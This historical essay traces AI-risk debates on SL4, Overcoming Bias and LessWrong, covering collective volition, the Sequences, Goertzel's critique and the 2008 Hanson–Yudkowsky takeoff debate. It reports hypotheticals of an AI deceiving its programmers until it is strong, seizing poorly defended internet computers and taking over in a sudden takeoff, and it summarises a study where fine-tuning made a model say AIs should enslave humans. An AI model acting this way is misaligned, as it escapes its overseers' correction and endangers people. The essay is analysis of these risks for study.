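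SL4 members found the idea of a collective volition hard to follow. Michael Roy Ames wrote in June 2004 that it was confusing to speak of a collective volition as *doing* anything, since he took it to be data that the AI would use to find out what humans want. Yudkowsky agreed that his wording was confusing, "but I was describing a confusing thing". He did not want an AI whose fixed goal was to satisfy people's preferences, because it could reach that goal by altering people until they were easily satisfied. He wanted the AI to work out what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, and to treat its own decision-making as an approximation to that. Humankind might then decide to change the procedure, or to have something other than an AI. This removes the incentive to alter people, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on how good the approximation is.

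In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, Goertzel (2005) asked what would happen if people who became superhumanly wise settled into one of a few stable outlooks, with circumstances largely determining which one. The machine would presumably choose the most common outlook, and Goertzel was not at all comfortable with deciding the next phase of the universe that way. Yudkowsky had provided for a "Last Judge" who could look at the result and call it off, but Goertzel thought the matter too subtle for a yes-or-no decision.

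He suggested doing the extrapolation in rounds. Living people would study the first prediction and change their minds as they saw fit, and the machine would then extrapolate again from the people they had become. They could begin to trust the answer once several rounds in a row gave nearly the same one. He liked this because it kept the existing human race in charge of its own fate. He also said he was offering the idea mainly for amusement, since an accurate extrapolator would be far harder to build than a superhuman AI. If he was right, this is a more damaging point than his objection about outlooks, because the dangerous machine would come first.

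Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, called the new theory an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good". But he objected that there might be no single answer for the predictions to converge on. In that case the machine would decline to create a superintelligence, and nothing would stop someone else from building one by other means. He also doubted that the institute could beat Google, IBM or the Department of Defense, or keep its work if it did. He recalled that in 1977 the government had suppressed the work of George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who had filed a patent application for an encryption device.

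He also pointed out that the paper mocked machines that confuse people with smiley faces, yet relied on its own machine to recognise human screams. He was less convincing when he cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem against the institute's plan to prove mathematically that an AI's goals would never change. The theorem says that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, but it does not follow that a statement about the AI's goals would be one of them.

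Yudkowsky did not publish the promised repairs. A reader commenting on his December 2008 Overcoming Bias essay, *What I think if not why*, pointed out that he had marked the 2004 text as slightly obsolete in the year he wrote it and had reported no progress since.

### The list empties

From November 2006 Yudkowsky's arguments about AI increasingly appeared on Overcoming Bias, and SL4 continued with less to discuss. In February 2009, in *simplistic models of capability growth*, Hines (2009) asked members to write down the models in their heads so that they could compare them. In his first model, capability grows in proportion to effort, or dc/dt = k·e, where c is capability, e is effort and k is the growth per unit of effort. Effort comes from outside, so a machine's own ability never speeds up its improvement, and with steady effort it improves in a straight line. Yudkowsky's 1998 equation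 had assumed that a machine's ability does speed up its improvement.

Former members had several explanations for the decline. One had started commenting on Overcoming Bias because he thought many potential readers would not bother to subscribe to a list. Another blamed weak moderation, the lack of links between messages and, above all, repetition, which persisted despite the list's preference for not rehashing the basics.

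In March 2011 a subscriber proposed formally closing SL4 and preserving its archive. He received few replies, and they were mixed. He followed up with a comparison of activity on several sites, which put LessWrong about a thousand times ahead. He had said he would stay another month for any discussion, and at the end of it he left, reporting that only spam had arrived.

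## Overcoming Bias and the Sequences, 2006–2009: teaching reasoning first, then the case about AI

AI was a side topic when Overcoming Bias opened on 20 November 2006. The first two posts listed in LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* are by Robin Hanson. One explains how to join the blog, and the other, *Hide Sociobiology Like Sex?*, is about what to teach children. The wiki lists the blog's usual subjects as psychology, economics, statistics and decision theory, with "even a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then".

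In the founding statement of Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that people lean towards overconfidence and wishful thinking and, worse, tend to believe they have already corrected for this. He proposed spending a bit less effort on each particular topic and a bit more on becoming less biased in general. Contributors could write about other topics that illustrated a bias or a way to correct one.

In 2003 US senators denounced Hanson's Policy Analysis Market, a plan for betting on political events. Hanson recalled in a short biography that his colleagues liked the denunciation, that the fuss helped him get tenure in 2005, and that tenure allowed him to start blogging. He became a research associate of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about the same time, and the blog carried the institute's name. A disclaimer said that neither the institute nor Oxford University endorsed the opinions on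 the blog, but readers could easily overlook it. In October 2008, when Yudkowsky was one of the blog's two main writers, a blogger, nameandnature (2008), introduced Overcoming Bias to friends simply as the blog of the Oxford institute.

Several contributors came from the older lists. Timelines Wiki describes an early snapshot with 21 names, including five of the thirteen people who commented on Vinge in 1998 (Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg and McCluskey). The snapshot also lists Finney, the economist Justin Wolfers and the philosopher Michael Huemer. A notice published three days after the launch, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), singled out the transhumanists, but a visitor who had never heard of the Singularity would have found plenty to read.

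People who wanted to post had to send Hanson a link to a thoughtful essay on bias, and he decided whom to accept, but anyone could comment. In 1999 Yudkowsky had tried to gather a select group of writers by making people apply to join his Singularitarian list, and had left open argument to the Extropians. The blog let him have both in the same place.

Hanson and Yudkowsky did most of the writing. Overcoming Bias' *About* page counts a few dozen authors in all, but *Misc Meta*, a housekeeping post, names only eight with ten or more contributions. In *Overcoming Bias After One Year*, Hanson reported half a million visits, a bit over two posts a day and more than twelve thousand comments, or roughly sixteen per post. He was still a little disappointed, because blogging was "less of a conversation than I'd hoped", and he doubted that others would build on ideas he had put out so quickly. He cut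 back from six posts a week to three. Yudkowsky went on posting daily, so from the blog's second year he wrote more of it than Hanson, its founder.

The blog's audience kept growing, and early in 2008 Yudkowsky celebrated its millionth visit in *Penguicon & Blook* (2008). If his count and Hanson's measure the same thing, the blog had as many visits in those few months as in its first year. The search engine Technorati ranked it among the top ten economics blogs. On his page *Overcoming Bias*, Yudkowsky put the blog's traffic during his time there at about 250,000 page views a month.

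### Why Yudkowsky turned to reasoning

A former SL4 member gives one explanation for why Yudkowsky taught reasoning first in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*. The writer remembers Yudkowsky arguing on the list that advanced AI was dangerous by default, and eventually agreed. So did many other members, but they could not help him build a Friendly AI. The writer thought they were intelligent enough but "just didn't know how to think very good". In one exchange, the writer got some basic Bayesian reasoning wrong, which frustrated Yudkowsky so much that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem.

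The memoir dates from about twenty years later, and its author admits to remembering parts of the story only hazily. The guide may well have had other causes. But the account fits what Yudkowsky wrote at the time, and it explains why he spent so long on the blog teaching reasoning to readers who had not asked him about AI. He had already won over a number of people on SL4, but this had done him little good, because he needed colleagues.

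In 2008, when Yudkowsky was planning to turn his posts into a book, a reader named Tom McCabe asked what it would achieve. McCabe argued that people already involved with the Singularity Institute knew the posts, and that buyers with no interest in transhumanism were unlikely to help save the world. Yudkowsky replied that this was a way to annoy everyone "who isn't already in the cult", then admitted to an "obvious ulterior motive". He hoped that, seven years after publication, he could hire researchers who had read a short popular book as graduate students, then a much longer one, and then a few dozen books of technical mathematics, until they could think about Friendly AI "without their head exploding". He also hoped that hedge-fund traders who had read the popular book as undergraduates would pay for it all. He added that most of the institute's recruits at that time had read what he wrote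 ten years earlier, which was garbage by his present standards.

McCabe was not persuaded. He pointed out that the old writings were about transhumanism, which gives people a compelling reason to stay involved, and he doubted that many would study rationality intensively without one. He also thought that 99 percent of humanity would never help, however successful the institute became. Yudkowsky himself had told Samantha Atkins in 2000 that only a rather small number of people needed to understand. He still expected to need few researchers, but he now accepted that he would have to address many readers to find them.

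### What a reader learned

Bayes' theorem is a rule of probability for working out how much evidence should change a belief. Yudkowsky's guide starts with a problem about breast cancer. One percent of women aged forty who are routinely screened have the disease. The test is positive for 80 percent of the women with the disease and 9.6 percent of those without it. How likely is it that a woman in this group who tests positive has breast cancer?

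Most people guess somewhere around 70 or 80 percent, because they remember how often the test detects a cancer and forget how rare cancer is. It is easier to count. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy women, about 950 also test positive. That makes 1,030 positive results, of which 80 are real:

80 ÷ 1,030 ≈ 7.8 percent.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the test, the odds of cancer are 1 to 99. A woman with cancer is about 8.3 times (80 ÷ 9.6) as likely to test positive as a healthy woman, so a positive result raises the odds to 8.3 to 99, which is again 7.8 percent. The result is strong evidence, but the probability of cancer was very low before the test. If healthy women also tested positive 80 percent of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the doctor would learn nothing from the result. People tend to collect facts that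 fit what they believe, but to apply the theorem they must also ask how well those facts fit the alternatives.

The guide reached people outside the lists. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan wrote that an essay by Yudkowsky had helped him understand Bayes' theorem, or had at least given him the illusion of understanding it. Horgan had interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, and it went badly because Horgan had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Ray Kurzweil.

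The blog's lessons were mostly less mathematical, and one was about what it means to understand something. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post *Why I'm Blooking* said he used to think he understood gravity because he knew it was the curvature of space-time. He had since realised that he could not use the phrase to predict anything, and had bought textbooks on general relativity and quantum physics. Another reader looked back through the posts and found that ideas that had once seemed new were now obvious, because they had "wormed into my ways of thinking".

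### One post a day

Yudkowsky began writing a post every day in August 2007. In *Why I'm Blooking*, he explained that a formal paper took him about four months of full-time work, although he could write emails almost as fast as he could type. He suspected that he kept rereading and adjusting his papers instead of adding to them. A daily deadline stopped this. He tried to finish each post within an hour, or within three, and published it before it was perfect. By his own account, he kept this up for more than 600 days, until May 2009. He meant the posts as raw material for a book, so he did not have to get everything right the first time.

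He started with biases, evidence and how people protect beliefs from being tested. He turned to evolution in late 2007, then wrote a long series on how words mislead and, in the spring of 2008, an even longer one on quantum physics. In *Penguicon & Blook* he told readers that he wanted to finish the serial material on rationality first. He said he might then spend a month or two on transhumanist subjects, with a self-imposed deadline of August 2008, either on Overcoming Bias or on the Singularity Institute's blog, which was almost inactive.

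Some readers wanted Yudkowsky to write about transhumanism on Overcoming Bias, but one asked him to do it elsewhere, so that nobody would connect Bayesian reasoning with "a perceived fringe ideology". The risk was real, but Yudkowsky had reason to take it. People who had followed his posts for a year and found them sound were likely to give him a hearing on a subject they would have laughed at if they had met it first. He wrote about morality and AI on Overcoming Bias during the summer of 2008. That autumn, posts on the blog discussed the speed of an AI takeoff, and in January 2009 he described what a future worth living in might be like.

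### The case about AI

Four of the essays together make most of Yudkowsky's argument that an AI will have bad goals unless its makers take great care. He did not publish them as a set, and their order of publication differs slightly from the natural order of the argument because the essay on wishes appeared first.

#### Possible minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (25 June 2008), Yudkowsky objected to questions about what "AIs" will do. He compared having a word for AI to having a word for everything that isn't a duck. Humans are a natural class, he argued, because they share one brain architecture. They share it because evolution strongly conserves genes that many other genes depend on. Artificial minds need not have anything in common, and any two of them might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

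He put a rough number on the variety. If a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind, there are two to the power of a trillion possible specifications. Each is a chance for a claim about all minds to be false, or for a claim about at least one mind to be true. So for almost any consistent property a person can imagine, some possible mind has it. Some possible superintelligences are kind and others are indifferent, so nobody can tell which a particular machine is just from its being intelligent, without looking at how it works.

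This argument refutes the belief, which Yudkowsky had held in 1998, that any sufficiently intelligent being would arrive at the right morality. But one commenter asked why the machine should be a "mind" at all, given what people want from it, and suggested dropping the word because it only caused confusion. This is a good point, because engineers do not pick designs at random. Most possible strings of computer code do nothing useful, but people still write spreadsheet programs because they select the few strings that do what they need. Bostrom had relied on much the same idea when he could not imagine why anyone would build a machine to make park benches. To show that the danger was likely, Yudkowsky had to show that people who tried to build a good machine would probably fail.

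#### Stating a wish

In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", from November 2007, Yudkowsky used an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump to examine what happens when people tell a machine what they want. The device contains a small time machine that resets time until a chosen condition comes true, so its owner experiences only a history in which the condition holds. It makes certain outcomes probable but has no intelligence or malice.

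The owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. In a hurry, he sets the pump to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body away from the building, which satisfies the setting he chose.

He could add that she must be alive, and then that she must be uninjured. But he would also object if she survived because a firefighter died in her place, or survived without her memory, and he would not have thought of either until it happened. A request to another person can be short because the other person already cares about all these things. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only if whatever grants it judges outcomes by the same standards as the person making it, and in that case the person hardly needs to state the wish.

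A commenter on *Magical Categories*, the next essay in the argument, later objected that companies are far more likely to build early AIs to raise the value of the firm than to make people happy, and that a goal measured in dollars "seems fairly unambiguous". Another reader answered that dollars mean something only as tokens in an enormous game that people have agreed to play, so a machine would have to understand a great deal about people before it could pursue dollars as its owners intended. Without that understanding, it could follow the instruction by simply increasing the number in a bank's computer.

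The answer is fair, though the example of the pump exaggerates the danger in one respect. The pump searches every possible history, so it can find the most perverse way to satisfy a condition. A weak machine has only a few ways to satisfy it, and its owner can usually notice a bad one and change the instruction. A badly stated wish becomes a catastrophe only when the machine is powerful enough that the owner cannot take the wish back.

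#### Teaching by example

Bill Hibbard had proposed, roughly, that a machine could learn what people care about from examples, even if nobody could write it all down. In August 2008, Yudkowsky used the SL4 dispute about Hibbard's smiling faces to set out the general problem with this idea in *Magical Categories*.

He told the story of the army's tank detector again, and it is more troubling in this version because the researchers were careful. They trained the network on 100 of their 200 photographs and tested it on the other 100, all of which it classified correctly. It failed only when the Pentagon tried it on its own photographs. In both halves of the original set, the weather differed in the same way between photographs with tanks and those without, so testing on the second half could not reveal the mistake. Even if the story is a legend, success on one set of examples does not guarantee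 success on examples from another source.

The essay also includes some arithmetic, which is easier to follow with a smaller example. There are 16 possible pictures made of four pixels that are each black or white. A "concept", in Yudkowsky's sense, is any way of sorting the pictures into yes and no, and there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to do that. If a teacher labels 12 of the 16 pictures, the other four can each be sorted either way, so 16 concepts fit the teacher's labels. Yudkowsky's own example was a black-and-white picture with 256 pixels on each side. It has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible pictures, and the number of concepts is 2 to the power of *that* number. No teacher could label more than a tiny fraction of the pictures. The learner has to choose among the remaining concepts by some preference of its own, which statisticians call its inductive bias,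 and nothing guarantees that this preference matches the teacher's.

A reasonable preference for simple rules works well enough for most everyday categories. Yudkowsky thought that moral categories were different, because people keep adjusting their boundaries in light of everything else they value. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to withdraw her feeding tube. A machine shown any number of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not learn from them whether switching off life support is murder. No ancient Greek was on life support, so the considerations that matter in Schiavo's case did not affect how anyone labelled the examples.

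The best objection came from Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind. He agreed that building a machine to maximise happy faces was a bad idea, since the goal was too shallow to reflect what the machine's makers meant. But he thought that the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions was a key to intelligence, perhaps the most important one. He wrote that a superintelligence might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, but it would not do so because it mistook a smiling face for a happy person.

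Legg was very probably right about what a superintelligence would understand. But he conceded most of Yudkowsky's argument by granting that it might still have the wrong goal. Better abstractions would not stop a machine with the wrong goal from doing harm. Even one that classified every smile exactly as Hibbard did, Yudkowsky wrote, would take a person's face, wire it into a permanent smile and "start xeroxing".

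Years later, other readers continued the argument under the same post, though none of them could point to a working system. One said that an AI might be able to design smarter successors before it understood human values, and the successors would then inherit its mistake. A second reader answered that this would happen only if the designers kept the machine's goals separate from the rest of its learning. If its moral sense developed along with everything else, it should get better at morality as it got better at mathematics. A third objected that a machine free to revise its goals could most easily satisfy them by replacing them with something trivial, such as a number that keeps going up. The second reader replied that such a machine would be useless, not a threat.

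Yudkowsky repeated his warning that Hibbard's machine would seem to work while it was weak, and a commenter thought this understated the problem. The commenter argued that the smiles a young machine could earn honestly would be trivial compared with those it could make later, so once it understood its situation, its overwhelming reason to behave well would be to deceive the programmers. The lesson about mammograms applies to testing such a machine. Suppose a tester thinks a machine is equally likely to have the right goals or the wrong ones, and either kind would pass the tests 99 percent of the time. After the machine passes, the tester should still think the two equally likely.

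One reader of the essay found its tone belittling and told Yudkowsky that rudeness keeps both sides from thinking clearly. Another agreed with his general point but thought the smiley faces were one of the stupidest examples he could have chosen, and would have preferred the example of a drug in the water supply that made everyone content. Yudkowsky had used that example against Hibbard in 2003.

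Experiments with language models now bear on both halves of the dispute. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes a model trained on some 6,000 examples in which it supplied insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, saying for example that AIs should enslave humans. Almost the same training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model plainly had a concept of harm, much as Legg would have expected, but the training changed its behavior well beyond what the examples contained, as Yudkowsky had warned. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not that ordinary training usually goes wrong.

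#### Getting it nearly right

Yudkowsky argued in "Value is Fragile", which he posted on 29 January 2009, that a machine with roughly human values might not produce even a roughly good future. He claimed that human value has many parts and that losing a single part can ruin the whole.

His example was boredom, the subject of an essay he had published eleven days earlier. A mind with almost every human value except the wish to avoid repetition would find the best experience it could and repeat it until the end of time, throughout all the space it could reach. Nothing in that universe would be cruel or even unpleasant, but hardly anything in it would seem worthwhile to a human being. He concluded that a future would contain almost nothing of value unless the minds that shaped it had inherited human morals in detail.

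Goertzel made the main objection in 2010. He doubted that human value was particularly fragile and called it "fairly robust", because it had changed a great deal over time, already took several forms and would go on changing along with technology. The objection has some merit. Most people today would not want to live by the morals of ancient Greece, but they would hardly call an ancient Greek's life worthless, so a future need not match present values exactly to be worth having. But all the variation he mentioned is among human beings, who have the same kind of brain and all get bored, so it is not much of a guide to what happens when one of those shared parts is missing.

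Goertzel had taken the claim to mean that a machine with roughly human values would rapidly diverge into something with little or no respect for them. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Ben Goertzel* corrected him, saying the main problem was that it is quite hard to give a machine even roughly human values, and that most programmers underestimate how complex those values are and reach for quick solutions. But this is closer to the point of the essays on wishes and categories. That a defender and a critic could give different accounts of the same essay helps explain why people began asking for the argument in one piece.

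### The argument in instalments

Yudkowsky posted on nearly every one of the more than 430 days between the essay on wishes and the essay on fragile value. Someone who had read along since 2007 took the argument in small steps and had usually accepted the premises of a conclusion before reaching it. This was a good method for presenting a claim that most people would reject on first hearing. But it had a drawback, which follows from Yudkowsky's own lessons in probability. Small doubts about the separate steps compound into a large doubt about the whole, and a reader who accepts one step in November and another in June is unlikely to combine them.

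The instalments were an obstacle for people who arrived late. One reader told Yudkowsky in 2008 that newcomers might open a hard post from the middle of a series, give up and never come back, and admitted to finding a backlog tedious after missing a few days. Another said that in a few years almost nobody would rediscover the posts, and asked who was reading three-year-old posts on other blogs. Yudkowsky called his material "heavily interdependent", advised people to read it in chronological order, and linked to a graph of the dependencies between posts.

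In 2008 he planned to write a summary in the form of a short popular book, but only after a series of electronic books and a 500-page hardcover. Once the full version existed, he could condense it "with a clean conscience". Readers did some of the condensing first. Zahra (2009), in *Overcoming Bias Summaries*, set out to reduce each of the posts to a single sentence and invited someone to do the same for Hanson's. The LessWrong page *Less Wrong 2008 Articles Summaries* covers a year's worth of posts in slightly more detail. But readers can't tell from a list of several hundred summaries which dozen matter for AI, so the list doesn't amount to an argument.

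The collected edition, *Rationality*, appeared only in 2015. An announcement describes hundreds of posts arranged in 26 thematic series and quotes Yudkowsky's preface, in which he saw "a large number of things I did completely wrong". He said he was fine with that, since finding no mistakes would have meant he had learned nothing since 2009.

### Goertzel asks for the argument

The missing summary became a public issue in October 2010. The Singularity Institute had helped to fund Goertzel's open-source AI project, OpenCog, in 2008. For a time he was the institute's Director of Research in title, though he directed only OpenCog, and he was still one of its advisers. But when he blogged about his AI work that autumn, readers influenced by the institute filled the comments with hopes that he would fail. One told him that going ahead with an AI without being completely sure it was safe would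 be committing "the Holocaust".

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, called the belief behind these comments the "Scary Idea". This was the belief that anyone who progressed towards advanced AI without a design that was provably safe, or something close to it, would very likely bring the human race to an involuntary end. He accepted that AI might wipe out humanity in the worst case, but objected to the claim that it probably would. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for the idea. He asked people to send him a link if such an argument existed, and promised to revise his post if they did.

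Since he could not find the argument, he wrote one out himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so a roughly human set of values may not be good enough.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will very likely produce a machine with no respect for people's right to exist.

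He found the first point reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sense of connection to other beings. He agreed much less with the rest. He thought a sudden takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate its probability, and he expected machines to approach the takeoff level somewhat gradually. He had no strong view on how a takeoff would turn out if the machine seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He thought the outcome would depend on features of the machine that nobody could yet identify.

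His list includes the variety of possible minds and the fragility of value, but almost nothing on the best part of the Sequences, which explains why a careful builder would fail when stating a goal or teaching it by example. Without that explanation, his first point looks like a claim that engineers choose minds at random. Some of the fault was his, since he said he had read the material. But the essays also presented the central step poorly if a critic could skim several hundred of them and miss it.

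Goertzel also argued that a proof of safety might be impossible. A proof about a physical machine depends on assumptions about physics, which scientists sometimes revise. It also needs a precisely stated goal, and nobody knew how to state "safety" or "Friendliness" precisely. He connected this to Yudkowsky's own point about the complexity of value, since value that is too complicated to write down is also too complicated to prove theorems about. He also suspected that any mind running on affordable hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. His own design for a safe machine, GOLEM, needed far too much computing power to be practical.

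He wanted people to build artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and decide from the results whether to go further or pause. He acknowledged that this plan was unacceptable to anyone who accepted the Scary Idea, because one of the early machines might rapidly become far more intelligent before anyone had finished studying it. He worried more about nasty people misusing early AI. He also thought that delay would harm people, since advanced AI could cure diseases. In answer to the comment about the Holocaust, he suggested that people who refused to build beneficial AI were "killing my grandma".

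When someone made a similar complaint on LessWrong, a reader replied that the Sequences and the 2008 debate on takeoff had already covered nearly every point several times. This was largely true, but it did not help anyone who wanted to check the reasoning. The person who had complained answered that nobody could tell AI researchers to read hundreds of posts of marginal importance, and that experts needed a short document from which to estimate the risk themselves. Goertzel described his usual conversation with people from the institute. He would ask why his AI would kill everyone, and they would say that the argument was complex but that he would understand it if he read LessWrong. When he said he had read it and asked for a systematic version, they told him that nobody had found the time to write one.

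Another reader then summarized the case in a single comment. The comment argued that a machine as clever as a good programmer will improve itself if that serves its goals, and will soon be far cleverer than any person. It will care only about what its makers put into it, explicitly or otherwise. It need not hate people to harm them, because a powerful machine busy with something else can trample them the way people trample ants. The reader added that most people reject one of the premises because of cognitive biases that are hard to overcome.

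Goertzel found this ironic because Hanson, who had founded the blog on overcoming bias, did not accept the Scary Idea either. Goertzel thought it at least as plausible that emotion was affecting the believers, through fear of the unknown or the satisfaction of belonging to a group that understands the world better than everyone else. Neither diagnosis is evidence about AI, and each could also apply to the man who made it.

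They were closer on the substance. In the same discussion Goertzel wrote that he strongly suspected a hard takeoff would follow once an AI reached the level of a smart computer scientist, unless its makers had given it goals that worked against one. He went further here than he had on his own blog, but said he had no compelling argument for this suspicion. He thought the posts on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong had convincingly established only that the probability was well above zero. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, took up the dispute again with Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), and began by listing the points on which they agreed.

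## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008 on how fast an AI could take over

The essays on minds and wishes explain how a machine could end up with bad goals. Yudkowsky thought people would not have time to notice and correct the mistake. In November and December 2008 he and Hanson argued about this on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared, often posting within a day of each other. Readers took part in the comments. Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with the Singularity Institute, wrote two guest posts about copying human brains into computers, and the economist James Miller wrote one called "Billion Dollar Bots".

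The main question was whether a single AI could "go foom", slang for a sudden hard takeoff inside one project while the rest of the world continues at its old pace. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects 55 of the posts, including 27 by Hanson and 25 by Yudkowsky. Two of the 55 come from a first round in June 2008.

On 18 November Hanson listed the points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and it would more likely than not arrive within a century. Programmers might write it directly or copy it from a brain. Some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that one hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky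 put it above 10 percent.

A danger to everyone alive deserves some attention even at half a percent, so people can hold either estimate and still care about AI. The odds matter more for the last step of the unfriendly-AI claim, the ranking of AI among existential risks. A sudden takeover by a machine with unknown goals probably outranks the other risks if its chance is 10 percent, but is one risk among several if its chance is half a percent.

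### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson also expected very fast change. He had published his figures that June in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which describes human history as a series of growth modes. In each mode, the economy (or, for early humans, the population) doubles at a fairly steady interval until a rare innovation starts a much faster mode.

| Growth mode | Time to double | Speed-up over the mode before |
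|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold |
| The next mode, as Hanson projected it | A week to a month | 60- to 250-fold |

Hanson's range in the last row is somewhat too short by his own figures, because fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. Either range would mean far faster growth than anyone has lived through. Hanson counted nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, and concluded that the next change might already be overdue. If it came on as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

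The pattern rests on two jumps, and perhaps two older, vaguer ones. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson had claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. During the debate, he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as it had.

Hanson pictured the whole world economy speeding up, so that many firms and people would share in the growth. He argued that most improvements are small and come from the people who build and use things, and that a large gain in one part of a system usually does little for the whole. Even radical nanotechnology would only make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was less than 10 percent of American GDP. About two-thirds of all income in rich countries went to wages, so he looked for an innovation that could replace human workers in general.

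Hanson's candidate was whole brain emulation, the uploading that Bostrom had mentioned in 1998. Engineers would scan a particular brain in great detail. They would need to understand how each kind of neuron part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, but not how the mind works. In the debate he guessed that this would take two to six decades, and he thought it would come before hand-coded AI, which most veteran AI researchers considered many decades off. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Factories could then produce skilled workers much faster than parents and schools can, so the economy would take off even if no machine was cleverer than the person it copied.

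Hanson thought that in this scenario human wages might fall so low that most people could not live on them, while the owners of land and of businesses that served the machines grew rich. But he thought robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people, much as nobody fears that short people will murder tall people. An emulation would also start with human values, which would avoid most of the problems Yudkowsky described in his essays on wishes and fragile value.

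### Engelbart's team and the leaking of ideas

Hanson began the November exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and repeat the cycle until it can "burst out" and dominate most industries. He asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists and say what would convince them that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

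The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make tools that would help people make better tools. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson gave the same explanation he had given for AI research in 1998, that progress needs many small insights, which accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds, or a single mind, to be an exception.

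His next post was about what lets one competitor pull far ahead of the others. The gap tends to be wider when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when each win brings resources that make the next win easier. It tends to be narrower when competitors buy from one another, use the same standards, or can see and copy what the leader is doing. The first form of life on Earth apparently wiped out every trace of any other. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

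Yudkowsky objected to Hanson calling an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate, because he thought a machine could be more powerful than everyone else and still be Friendly. Hanson rewrote the sentence, and Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own. One was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. He thought that this and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

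He also gave reasons to think that less of what an AI project gained would spread to others. Engelbart was likely to share the mouse with fellow scientists because they wanted much the same things he did, while AI projects with different values would have less reason to cooperate. Any number of people can also use a good design, but an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could stop other AIs from using them.

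Engelbart's case shows that a feedback loop is not enough unless it is strong. It is weaker evidence about AI, because better software helped his engineers work but did not change their brains, and Yudkowsky's argument was about a machine that could change the equivalent of its brain.

### Evolution, brains and recursion

Yudkowsky looked for precedents much further back than farming. He wrote that nothing much happened in the first nine billion years of the universe. A star that burned longer than its neighbours did not pass on its longer life to other stars. Then a molecule began to copy itself, and errors made some of the copies better at copying themselves.

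To show why this mattered, Yudkowsky supposed that the molecule had one chance in 10³⁰ of forming by accident and then made ten billion copies, which would make its pattern ten billion times more common. He argued that the copying errors were far more important, because they produced neighbouring designs, and the better ones survived and varied in turn. Everything alive descends from that beginning, and "the mountains and hills" contributed nothing. Nobody, he argued, could have predicted a squirrel by extrapolating from the stars. Hanson replied that he couldn't imagine what in this history Yudkowsky expected him to dispute.

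The human brain was the second precedent. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Yudkowsky called both natural selection and the brain "optimization processes", meaning that they can find very small targets in a very large space of possibilities.

In both cases, he argued, the process that makes the improvements stays almost unchanged. He had told Hanson in 1998 that human intelligence had never redesigned itself. The same was true of natural selection, which builds better cats without being improved by them. A few events, such as the evolution of sex, did change how natural selection works, and he thought that such events begin new epochs. An AI that could redesign every level of itself would have no such unchanging part. Every improvement would go into the process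 that makes the improvements, which is what he meant by recursion.

In a hurried comment, Yudkowsky described a man pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the graph of the barrow's position over time is a straight line. If the barrow went faster the further it had gone, the graph would be an exponential curve. He claimed that fitting reasonable curves to the history of optimization, then applying them to an AI that put much of its output back into itself, would give a result that was "either flat" or "FOOM", depending on whether the AI was below or above a threshold.

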